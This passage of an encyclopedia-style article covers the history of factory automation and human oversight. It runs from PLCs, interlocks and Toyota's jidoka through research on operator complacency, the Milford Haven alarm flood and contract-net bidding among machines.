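# Machine-to-machine collaboration in manufacturing and human oversight of automated production

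## Factory control and human oversight up to the 1980s

In machine-to-machine collaboration in manufacturing, machines jointly decide which of them does a task, when and how, without a person relaying or approving each decision. Human oversight of automated production is a person's real ability to understand what such a system is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it in time. Factories had automatic machinery for decades before machines made joint decisions, and much of the older equipment and practice remains in use beneath the newer systems.

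In a plant with several milling machines, the spindle of one may fail while a gear housing is on its way there. In an older plant, the operator tells the foreman, who remembers that another mill is idle and checks that it has the right clamps and cutter. The foreman then sends a driver over with the housing and changes the day's job list. The whole process takes perhaps twenty minutes. In a newer plant, the failed mill's controller sends out a fault message, software acting for the housing collects offers from the other mills and picks the one with the earliest finish, and a driverless cart changes its route. The housing arrives within a minute or two, and the foreman may learn of the change only from a log.

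At a halfway stage, the failed mill sends its fault message to a screen in the foreman's office, next to a list of idle mills, and the foreman still picks the replacement. This is data exchange, because data moves between machines and computers without anyone carrying it, but no machine decides where the housing goes. It becomes collaboration only when the machines choose the destination among themselves. A faster network alone does not achieve this. *Human in the Loop* (Turner, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a review of roughly a hundred works on people's role in automated manufacturing, cites an earlier survey that found research on "smart" factory objects had concentrated on communication and largely neglected how the objects interact with each other or with people.

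At the halfway stage, the foreman knows about every rerouting because nothing moves until the foreman has chosen. Once the machines choose, rerouting can happen without the foreman's knowledge, so somebody has to design a way to keep the foreman informed.

### The layers of factory control

Whether a person has time to make a decision depends on where it falls in the factory's control system. Engineers usually picture that system as the stack of layers in ISA-95, a standard from ISA, a society of automation engineers, based on a reference model from Purdue University. According to Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (2022), the model took shape in the early 1990s and became a standard in 2000, after the period described here. But the jobs in it are older, and people did many of them with clipboards and telephones before computers took over.

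| Layer | What it contains | Time scale | What people do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 | The physical process, with its sensors, motors and valves | Milliseconds upward | Fitters and electricians clear jams and replace worn parts |
| Level 2, control | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs): rugged industrial computers that read sensors and switch machines by fixed rules | Fractions of a second | Control engineers write and change the rules |
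| Level 2, supervision | Operator screens | Seconds to minutes | Operators watch readings, answer alarms, start and stop machines |
| Level 3 | The manufacturing execution system (MES), which releases, sequences and tracks orders | Seconds to days | Foremen and shift planners choose the order of jobs and the machine for each |
| Level 4 | Business planning software | Days to months | Planners set what the plant will make and what material it needs |

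The boundaries between levels are less clear than in the table. Control Global puts operator screens and supervisory software at level 2, while the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference page from a publisher of industrial communication standards, lists supervisory software among the systems that support level 3.

According to the same page, "real time" means something different at each level. Level 2 equipment responds in under a second. At level 3, information counts as real-time if it arrives within a few seconds of the event on the floor, and at level 4 if it arrives within a few hours of the end of the shift. If an event takes three seconds to show up in the production office, a PLC that runs through its rules every ten milliseconds has done so 300 times by then, so nobody can approve its actions one by one.

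Rerouting the gear housing is a level 3 decision, which a person has time to make. People made such decisions for most of the twentieth century.

### Transfer lines and the first PLCs

At the lower levels of factory control, people gave up individual decisions much earlier. A transfer line is a row of machine tools with a mechanism that automatically carries parts from one station to the next. American carmakers experimented with transfer machines for engines in the 1920s and 1930s, and the machines came to dominate US engine plants in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000). The word "automation" was still missing from standard dictionaries in 1955, when a witness before Congress explained it as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". The Joint Committee on the Economic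 Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) records that definition and then gives a more precise one based on feedback, in which sensing devices pass information back to earlier parts of the process so that the machinery can, for example, correct for a worn tool.

*Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a Reuters report of March 1956, described Ford's engine line at River Rouge, Detroit. Rough castings went in at one end and finished engine blocks came out at the other, 5,500 a day, with a handful of men in attendance. Coloured lights warned the technicians when drills and cutting edges were wearing out, and if nobody renewed them in time, the machine shut itself off. The men no longer swung blocks into position, and their work of reading lights and changing tools was already a narrow kind of oversight.

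Transfer machines were too rigid to handle even minor design changes, which became a problem when carmakers began to compete on horsepower and kept altering their engines. In the late 1950s, the industry switched to lines made of interchangeable blocks to regain some flexibility.

The controls were another source of trouble. They consisted of relays, electrically operated switches in which current in one circuit opens or closes another. Two relay contacts in a row mean "this and that", two side by side mean "this or that", and with enough of them an electrician can wire up the rules for a whole line. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) describes a line at Hydra-matic, the transmission division of General Motors, that was 420 feet long and had 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools. Lines of that kind usually had a cabinet of relays, timers and motor starters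 for each machine. Relays ran hot, their contacts bounced, and short circuits caused serious disruption. One estimate put the cost of a stopped line at $1,600 a minute, in 1965 dollars. Because the rules were in the wiring, changing a rule meant rewiring a cabinet.

In 1968 Hydra-matic's engineers wrote a specification for a "standard machine controller" to replace the relay panels. It had to survive vibration and nearby high voltage, keep its program through a power failure of up to twelve hours, accept 32 input signals (expandable to 256), and be easy to reprogram. Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs* adds that the unit had to show the status of its input and output signals, so that an electrician could see what the controller was responding to. Seven companies obtained the specification and three delivered prototypes in 1969. The computer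 maker DEC was first, in June, and Modicon was last, in November. Modicon's unit, the 084, grew out of a memo that the engineer Dick Morley had written on New Year's Day 1968. Morley told Dunn (2009), in *The father of invention*, that the memo called for a rugged design and no interrupts, among other things. A controller without interrupts goes through its rules in the same order every time, which makes its behaviour easy to predict.

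General Motors reported that relay controls had averaged 26 failures a month for every 100 machine inputs, and projected that the new controllers would reduce this to 8. It also reported that electrical maintenance fell from about 26 hours to 13. These figures deserve some caution because the data came almost entirely from DEC's unit, which had spent less than a year on a gear-grinding machine, and because Bill Stone, who presented them, had also presented the controller idea to the industry two years before. Factories bought the controllers quickly, which supports the claim that they were better than relays but not the exact margin. Control Engineering's publisher estimated in the early 1970s that 2,000 were already in service.

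DEC's product, though, did not last. It was programmed with Boolean expressions on punched tape, and every change required ordering a new memory board, which took about a week. The 084 used ladder logic, a notation that looks like a relay wiring diagram. Each "rung" shows the contacts that must be closed and, at the end, the output they switch on. Plant electricians could read it immediately and change it themselves. Hydra-matic replaced the other two prototypes in 1971 and kept the 084 for more than ten years. All three had met the specification, as Ball notes, so the outcome depended largely on whether the people on the factory floor could understand the controller.

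### An interlock between a press, a robot and a conveyor

Much of a PLC's work on a production line is interlocking. An interlock is a fixed condition that keeps one machine from acting until another machine, or a safety guard, signals a safe state. Interlocks can, for example, coordinate a press that stamps a part, a robot that lifts it out, and a conveyor that takes it away.

| Step | Action | The PLC permits it only when |
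|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot reaches into the press and takes the part | The press has stopped with its ram at the top |
| 2 | The robot sets the part on the conveyor | The arm is clear of the press and a sensor shows an empty place on the conveyor |
| 3 | The conveyor carries the part off | The gripper is open and the arm has lifted away |

When the arm is out of the press and the place on the conveyor is empty again, the PLC permits the next stroke and the cycle repeats. On a ladder diagram, step 2 is a single rung with two contacts, "arm clear" and "place empty", ahead of one output, "release part". If either contact is open, the output stays off, however urgent the order is.

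If the conveyor's motor burns out just after step 2, the part stays where it is, the sensor never detects an empty place, and the press cannot make its next stroke. If the engineer has included a timer, a lamp comes on after, say, five seconds. (General Motors' specification called for timers adjustable from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.) The machines then stay stopped until someone comes. Even if a second conveyor is running empty within the robot's reach, the robot does not use it, because no rung includes it.

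An engineer who had foreseen the burnt-out motor could have added a rung that sends the part to the second conveyor if the timer runs out and that conveyor has room. The part would then travel around the broken machine with no person involved, and a visitor would see no difference from the rerouting of the gear housing. But the engineer would have made that decision months earlier, for one fault and one alternative. If the second conveyor were also down, or full of parts for a more urgent order, the line would stop as before. Machines linked by interlocks exchange data constantly, but they do not collaborate, because an engineer has written all their responses in advance.

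Anyone who can read the diagram can work out beforehand what the line will do in every case it covers, which makes oversight easier. But the PLC depends on its sensors, which can be wrong. A dirty sensor can make an empty place look full, which stops the line unnecessarily, or make a full place look empty, so the robot sets one part down on top of another. When an interlock protects people as well as parts, engineers treat it as a safety function and set a limit on how often it may fail.

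### Jidoka: machines that stop and call a person

Toyota traces its principle of stopping production when something goes wrong to automatic looms. The loom that Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota group, completed in 1897 stopped by itself when the weft, the thread in the shuttle, broke or ran out. A 1905 model also stopped when one of the lengthwise warp threads broke. A power loom without such devices kept producing damaged cloth until somebody noticed, so a worker had to watch it. With them, according to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, one operator could run several looms at once. The Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology gives a figure of 30 to 50 looms per worker for the Type G loom of 1924. This figure is the company's own, but the mechanism is not in doubt, because JSME's *Non-Stop Shuttle Change Toyoda Automatic Loom, Type G*, a heritage listing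 by Japan's society of mechanical engineers, also describes the automatic stop for a broken warp or weft yarn. A device from 1925 guarded against operator mistakes by allowing a new shuttle into the loom's magazine only in exactly the right position. Toyota's *Kiichiro Toyoda Invents the Automatic Loom* counts it among the first failsafe mechanisms.

Toyota calls the principle jidoka in its car plants and translates the term loosely as "automation with a human touch". When a machine detects an abnormality, it stops, and a signal board called the andon lights up to alert a person, who finds and fixes the cause. Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* distinguishes the machine's own stop (mechanical jidoka) from the operator's (human jidoka).

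Jidoka was a method for quality and productivity, but it also works well as a design for oversight. The machine watches thousands of identical cycles for a rare fault, which people do badly, and a person handles the work that needs judgement. Because the machine has already stopped, the person can think without the fault getting worse, although everyone on the line knows that stopping it is expensive. The cord also gives ordinary workers both a physical means of halting production and standing permission to use it, whereas the River Rouge report mentions lights and automatic shut-off but no such right.

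However, the machine catches only abnormalities that somebody has thought of and built a detector for. A loom that stops for a broken thread will keep weaving in the wrong colour. Workers have to notice the other faults and pull the cord. But Toyota also presents jidoka as a way to free people from watching equipment, and a worker who is no longer watching is less likely to notice a fault that no detector covers. Toyota partly addresses this by having people do a job by hand first and learn what can go wrong before building that knowledge into a machine. This works for looms and presses, where the work changes slowly, but it is harder to see how it would work for a decision that nobody has ever made by hand.

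### What oversight requires

A lamp, a cord and a readable diagram each help, but none is enough alone. Researchers have recently tried to list everything that effective oversight requires. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a system can reliably reduce its risks only if they have the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), divides the task into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant signs are available and that people detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires that the person is able to act, which includes having permission, and that the action is feasible in the circumstances.

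Both works concern artificial intelligence, but they draw on decades of research into aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and their conditions apply to presses and conveyors with little adjustment. In a factory, those conditions amount to five requirements.

To oversee a machine, an operator first needs information, so a sensor has to register a jam and the warning lamp has to be where someone will see it. The operator must also understand the warning. A lamp that could mean any of twenty faults is of little help, and ladder logic was useful here. The operator also needs authority to stop the line without first finding a manager. Formal authority may have little effect, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting a system's output. The operator needs time as well, and cannot prevent damage that comes half a second after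 the first sign of trouble. Finally, there must be a working means of intervention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that assists a person and might need a stop button, and they call a button that does not function a "pseudo-option".

Oversight can fail if any one of the five requirements is missing. An operator may see the jam, understand it, and have the right and the time to act, but still fail because the stop button cuts power to the robot and leaves the press running. Gaube and colleagues point out that people in such cases are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. Both frameworks come from analysis, not experiment, and Gaube and colleagues applied theirs to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to factories.

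A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image of the loop to control engineering, where a sensor, a controller and an actuator form a closed loop that can include a human, and complains that the phrases now say little about who controls what. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, working as a gate, if the process cannot then produce a result, and on the loop, working as a switch, if it carries on.

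Suppose the foreman is at lunch when the mill fails. The screen may look the same whether the foreman must approve each new route or has two minutes to cancel it, but the gear housing waits under the first rule and takes the new route under the second.

Neither being in the loop nor being on it guarantees any of the five requirements, although people often treat being in the loop as the stronger position. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of industrial systems, describes arrangements in which software recommends an action and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and carry it out. But a foreman who approves a rerouting every minute for eight hours gives 480 approvals, and probably stops reading the recommendations within the first hour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux's distinction, concludes that approval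 given as a matter of routine supplies no oversight at all. That seems right, and it applies equally to a person on the loop who has a cancel button but doesn't know when to use it.

No one can approve or veto the fastest decisions, such as those of an interlock that acts within a hundredth of a second, but people can set its conditions beforehand, review how the line has behaved, and revise them. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and count it as a form of on-the-loop control, provided that someone can actually inspect and change the rules while the system is in service. Changing the rules in a relay cabinet was slow and costly, whereas an electrician could change those in the 084 by keying in a new rung.

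The later sections apply the five requirements to machines that bid for work, fleets of mobile robots and language models that run a line. Well before any of these reached a factory, the spread of automatic control had put many operators on the loop, where they sat through hours of normal running between faults. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to this work.

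## What monitoring automation does to operators, from 1983

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers who think operators are slow and unreliable automate every task they can specify in advance. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, whether or not people are good at them. Operators also have to cope with the designers' own mistakes. The paper's examples come from batch and continuous process plants and from aircraft cockpits, but this approach to automation is just as common among factory designers.

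After automation, operators usually have two jobs left: watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may now control the process like an inexperienced operator, and may be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or the last adjustment is making the readings swing. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

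Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Toyota's practice of having people do a job by hand before automating it likewise does little for anyone hired afterwards.

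Operators also have a short-term picture of what the plant is doing now and what it will probably do next, which psychologists later called situation awareness. In manual plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system within seconds can only act on what the screen shows at that moment.

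Bainbridge cites laboratory research, going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. Good automatic control also hides a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the controller can correct no further. For example, a machine tool that keeps adjusting for a worn cutter may produce good parts until the cutter breaks.

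The last step in the argument is about decisions made by computers. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why a check based on that judgement would be reliable.

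Bainbridge reported no new experiment, and some of her evidence is anecdotal. For example, managers at one plant had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Over the following decades, psychologists tested parts of her argument in the laboratory.

### Missed failures under steady automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the instruments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and 24 participants.

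The 1992 experiment used four gauges, which together went wrong 16 times every ten minutes. Usually the software detected the fault and reset the gauge. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem and press a key. For one group, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 for half the group and 9 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

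People whose software alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software was steady caught far fewer. The gap widened as the experiment went on. In the 1993 experiment, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. The steady group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

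Within the steady group, people overlooked about the same share of the software's misses whether it missed two faults in each block or seven. Those with the poorer software did no better despite having many more chances to learn that it needed watching. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch its misses. A warning in a training manual is therefore unlikely to keep a factory operator alert to a machine that behaves the same way every day.

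"Complacency" is a rather harsh word for this, because the same instructions told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel. When people in the 1993 study only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. This points to divided attention as the cause and fits poorly with Bainbridge's emphasis on the half-hour limit. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, and in the 1992 version the software missed something every few minutes. An operator on a night shift beside a machining line that has one fault a week has far less to detect.

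The task came from aviation. Its closest factory equivalent is probably loading parts and changing tools at three machines while software handles a fourth.

### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied how people take over when automation fails, again outside the factory. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and had to continue without it when it failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

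This suggests that the more a company automates, the worse its operators will cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The idea rests on a 2014 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) that three of them helped write.

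The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It divided work into four stages, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation counted as greater if software took over a later stage or a larger share of the same stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions from fully manual to most automated, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Tau runs from −1 (reverse order) to +1 (same order).

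| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance on taking over after a breakdown | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload as operators rated it | −0.24 | Lower, but not significantly |

The first row is the best supported. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the result for situation awareness barely passed a one-sided test of significance. Results also conflicted between experiments. The 1995 navigation experiment had one of the strongest results, −0.84 for both takeover and situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a simulated control task, and in the meta-analysis's coding of it, situation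 awareness rose with automation (+0.60) and takeover performance hardly changed.

The harm seemed most likely where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For the foreman with a failed mill, a screen could show which mills are idle and have the right clamps, or it could name the mill to use. Naming the mill is quicker on most days, but when the software goes down, a foreman who has only accepted suggestions for a year will have had little practice comparing mills.

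Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold for experts doing realistic work, so they tested it on professional operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found no such trade-off, and reported this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation, measures and results limited what the experiment could show. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether pooled data can predict performance in a complex plant, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee.

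Factories contain both sorts of work. One operator with one machining cell is in much the same position as the laboratory participants, so the pooled results are a reasonable guide there. They are a weaker guide for a plant-wide control room, where experienced staff work in teams and can ask each other for help.

### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

Bainbridge accepted that alarms have to detect rare faults if people cannot watch for them, but also warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. That happened on 24 July 1994 at an oil refinery near Milford Haven in South Wales, owned by Texaco and the Pembroke Cracking Company. An explosion there at 1:23 p.m. injured twenty-six people, according to Bradshaw's *Alarming Your Tank Farm* (2019).

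Accounts usually put the number of control room alarms in the last 11 minutes at 275, or 25 a minute. Guidance in the process industries commonly treats about ten alarms in ten minutes as the most that one operator can handle after an upset. The rate was therefore about 25 times the limit for one operator, or about 12 times if two operators shared the alarms equally. An operator who needed 30 seconds to read, understand and respond to each alarm could have dealt with 22 of them in that time.

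A flood like this can build up even if each alarm is sensible by itself. Suppose a conveyor motor fails. The robot feeding the conveyor reports that it is blocked, and the machine behind the robot reports a full buffer. The packing station reports that it has run out of parts, and three orders are flagged as late. Different engineers set these alarms at different times, each with a good reason. The operator sees seven messages about one broken motor, and the one that identifies the motor may already have scrolled off the screen.

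*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. The control panel graphics gave no overview of the process. The plant and its instruments were inadequately maintained, and someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators a better chance of understanding what was happening.

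Jidoka, Toyota's practice of stopping at the first abnormality, is hard to copy where operators try to keep equipment running through a disturbance. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for a loom and usually for a press. Stopping a refinery is complicated and expensive, so people have a strong reason to keep it going. Many factories have both kinds of equipment, such as a furnace and a row of lathes.

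Alarms cause trouble in smaller numbers too, if most of them are false. Suppose a machine jams once in 1,000 cycles, and a detector catches 99% of jams but gives a false alarm in 1% of normal cycles. In 1,000 cycles, it will signal about one real jam and ten false ones, so an operator who checks each alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) notes that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Operators then learn to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

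### Displays, practice and adaptive automation

One remedy is to improve what the operator sees. Bainbridge supports a suggestion to show the main process readings on directly wired instruments and the finer detail on software displays, so that the operator can still see the main readings if the computer fails. A quarter of a century after Milford Haven, Bradshaw similarly argues that many hazardous sites urgently need physical alarm panels with light and sound.

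Better displays also have drawbacks. A screen that is ideal for normal operation may hide the early signs of a problem. People also remember information better when they have to think about it, so Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display that required no effort.

Practice deals with the loss of skill more directly. The simplest form is to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that is impossible, they need a simulator, which can be crude if the aim is to teach how the process behaves but must be realistic if they have to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of tackling a problem. Bainbridge saw little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence when the instructions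 don't cover a fault. Plants where operators rarely have to step in may have to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least experience on the job, but this expense is hard to justify to a manager who bought the equipment to save on labour.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up the point about instructions. It argues that hardly any of the solutions from specialists in training, procedures and design would work unless people kept adjusting to circumstances, even though these specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a problem to remove or control. The paper offers no new measurements, but its argument matches what happens when a procedure does not quite fit the fault an operator is facing.

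Adaptive automation is a more ambitious remedy. The system hands tasks back and forth so that the operator gets help when busy and practice when not. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes a small test with another 24 young adults, who did three simulated flight tasks at once. Eighteen worked by hand for ten minutes, handed one task to software for ten minutes, then took it back, and went through this cycle four times. The other six did all three tasks by hand throughout. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, although the gain shrank with practice and was not significant for fuel management. Taking a task back caused no lasting loss of performance.

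These results were encouraging for short cycles, but the handovers followed a fixed schedule. A factory system would have to judge when an operator was overloaded, which is still difficult. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, the 2026 survey of industrial systems, cites a study that used wearable sensors to predict physical fatigue in 43 workers at a manufacturing site. The predictions were much less accurate for demographic groups missing from the training data. Mental load is even harder to assess, and the survey cites a 2025 review that found no reliable way to do so across different workplaces.

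The survey found no publicly documented and validated system that adjusts factory scheduling to workers' live condition and also takes in their feedback. Some robots respond to a person's mental load, but only by changing their own movements. Other controllers adjust the workflow and let a person override them, but respond only to the state of the machines and workpieces. Recent factory research of this kind has focused on measuring operators and has done little to confirm or overturn the older findings that operators miss failures and are slow to take over.

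### Calibrated trust and total error

Most of these remedies are meant, directly or indirectly, to produce calibrated trust, where people rely on a system about as much as its reliability in the circumstances justifies. Parasuraman and Riley call relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate without regard to the effect on people's performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the machinery.

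The gauge experiment clearly shows poor calibration, because people watched software with a constant miss rate equally badly whether it missed an eighth of the faults or nearly half. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make automation fail on purpose now and then to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Distrust can also hurt performance. In one study she cited, operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people let the computer assign most of the tasks when they had little to do, but took work back by overriding it much more often when they were busy.

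Automation can still reduce total errors, even if operators monitor it badly. Plants run normally nearly all the time, and in the pooled experiments, automation's benefit during normal running was larger and more certain than its harm after breakdowns. In the gauge experiment, the better software caught 14 of 16 faults without help. An alert operator who caught 80% of the faults the poorer software missed would bring the poorer software's total to between 14 and 15. If each fault ruins only a few parts, the better software with a distracted operator may well be cheaper.

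The answer changes if a single missed failure is very expensive or can injure someone. Software that prevents a thousand small errors a year may not be worth having if it leaves operators unable to handle the one failure that destroys a furnace. The average error rate is the wrong thing to compare in such cases. The plant needs either a safety function that does not depend on the operator's attention or operators with enough practice that they could realistically take over.

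### Watching a negotiation among machines

The operators in all these studies had to work out the state of something, such as a gauge, a reactor or an aircraft. When machines allocate jobs among themselves, the operator also has to work out why they made a particular decision.

Suppose the gear housing goes to a mill at the far end of the hall although a nearer one is idle. Every machine reports that it is healthy, and no gauge shows why the nearer mill wasn't chosen. It may lack the right clamp, or it may be reserved for the next hour for an urgent part. Its offer may have arrived too late to count. Or its record of tool wear may be wrong, so that its offers have been listing machining times that are far too long. The first two explanations are harmless and the third may be, but the fourth is a fault that will keep turning work away until somebody finds it.

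To tell which it is, the foreman needs to know which mills took part, what each one offered, what information each offer was based on and what rule picked the winner. The ordinary machine screens show none of this. By the time the foreman asks, the offers have expired and several later decisions depend on the first. Even if the foreman is right to send the housing to the nearer mill by hand, doing so may delay another part that was about to go there.

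Turner and colleagues cite a study of an autonomous control system for NASA satellites that had a simpler version of this problem. The system needed a good deal of human intervention to work correctly, but operators could not inspect its lower-level tasks, so they could not see its decisions or easily explain them. Inspection is harder when machines negotiate, because the reasons for a decision are spread across several machines, each of which holds only some of them.

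The foreman could fall back on judging results, such as the number of late orders. Bainbridge thought this kind of check was still possible when a computer decides faster than a person can follow. It would eventually reveal the mill with the wrong tool record, perhaps after a week of poor routing. Bainbridge wrote that if a person has to check the decisions rather than the results, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A rule such as "the earliest finish wins" would meet the condition on methods if the system keeps the losing offers as well as the winning one.

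## Machines that bid for work, 1980 to 2008

Rules like "the earliest finish wins" belong to a family of methods in which software announces a job and machines compete for it. Most of these methods trace back to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), an article about networks of computers. Smith wanted computers to divide up a problem that none of them had enough information to solve alone, without putting one computer in charge of the rest. The method uses business terms, but a "bid" is only a short message about what a computer can do and involves no money.

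### The contract net

A computer with a task to pass on acts as the task's manager. It announces the task with a brief description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle computers that meet the conditions can reply with a bid. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor. These roles end with the contract. A contractor can also split its task, announce the pieces and act as their manager.

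Smith tried this on a simulated network of sensors for mapping vehicle traffic. In one exchange, computer 25 could process signals but had no sensors, so it announced a task for computers in its area that had them. Computer 42 replied with its position and a list of its three sensors, and computer 25 awarded it the task, specifying two of them to use. Managers chose bidders by how well their sensors covered the area, while the sensor computers chose managers by distance.

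With this method, the gear housing's software would announce a milling job, listing the clamp and cutter required and allowing, say, two seconds for bids that give each mill's earliest finishing time. If two mills replied, the one that could finish first would get the job. If its spindle then failed, the software would announce the job again. Smith counted this ability to reassign work after a failure among the method's main benefits, along with the bidding's ability to continue when any single computer fails.

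If no bids arrive, the manager cannot tell whether every suitable machine is busy, none can do the job, or all of them ranked other jobs higher. Smith therefore let the manager demand an immediate reply of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". If all the replies are "busy", the manager can wait and try again, and if all are "ineligible", it can loosen the conditions. Smith meant these replies for computers, but a foreman needs the same information to find out why the nearer mill did not get the housing.

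Bids in the contract net are binding. A computer with several bids outstanding may win all the jobs at once and then have to queue them while other computers stand idle. Letting computers refuse awards would spread the work better but would take more messages. Smith accepted the uneven load and called such choices tentative.

### Bidding in factories

Parunak applied the idea to manufacturing in the 1980s. Parunak's chapter *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net* (reissued in 2012) introduces a factory control system that divides up tasks by negotiation. Bussmann (2003), in *An Agent-Oriented Design Methodology for Production Control*, describes the prototype, YAMS, in more detail. YAMS represented an engine plant as a hierarchy, with sections for blocks, oil pumps, cylinder heads and assembly, and workcells inside each section. A unit announced a job to the units below it, collected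 their bids and assigned the work. If the winner failed to do the job, the unit could ask for bids again.

YAMS also limited how much work could pile up. Each workcell and each stretch of the transport system had a program that tracked the pallets nearby and passed one on only if the number at the next place was below a physical limit. When a workcell slowed down, the flow of pallets towards it slowed by the same amount.

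Shaw and Whinston's *A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation* (1987) used the contract net to plan and control groups of flexible machines. Bussmann summarises simulations from the same line of work, which compared bidding with a central scheduler that always preferred the shortest processing time. One bidding scheme also preferred the shortest processing time, and another chose the earliest finish. Both did better than the scheduler in every case, because each workcell bid using its own current state while the scheduler used a copy that went out of date. The jobs were random and the scheduler was simple, so the result is better evidence for the value of current information than for bidding itself.

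Later researchers had machines quote a cost for each job and gave the job to the cheapest, so that they could measure every machine and the whole plant by one figure, profit. Bussmann doubted that a plant with more of this virtual profit would necessarily serve the company's real goals better. A supervisor who relied on the figure could not be sure, either, that a higher profit meant the plant was serving those goals better.

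### PROSA and holonic manufacturing

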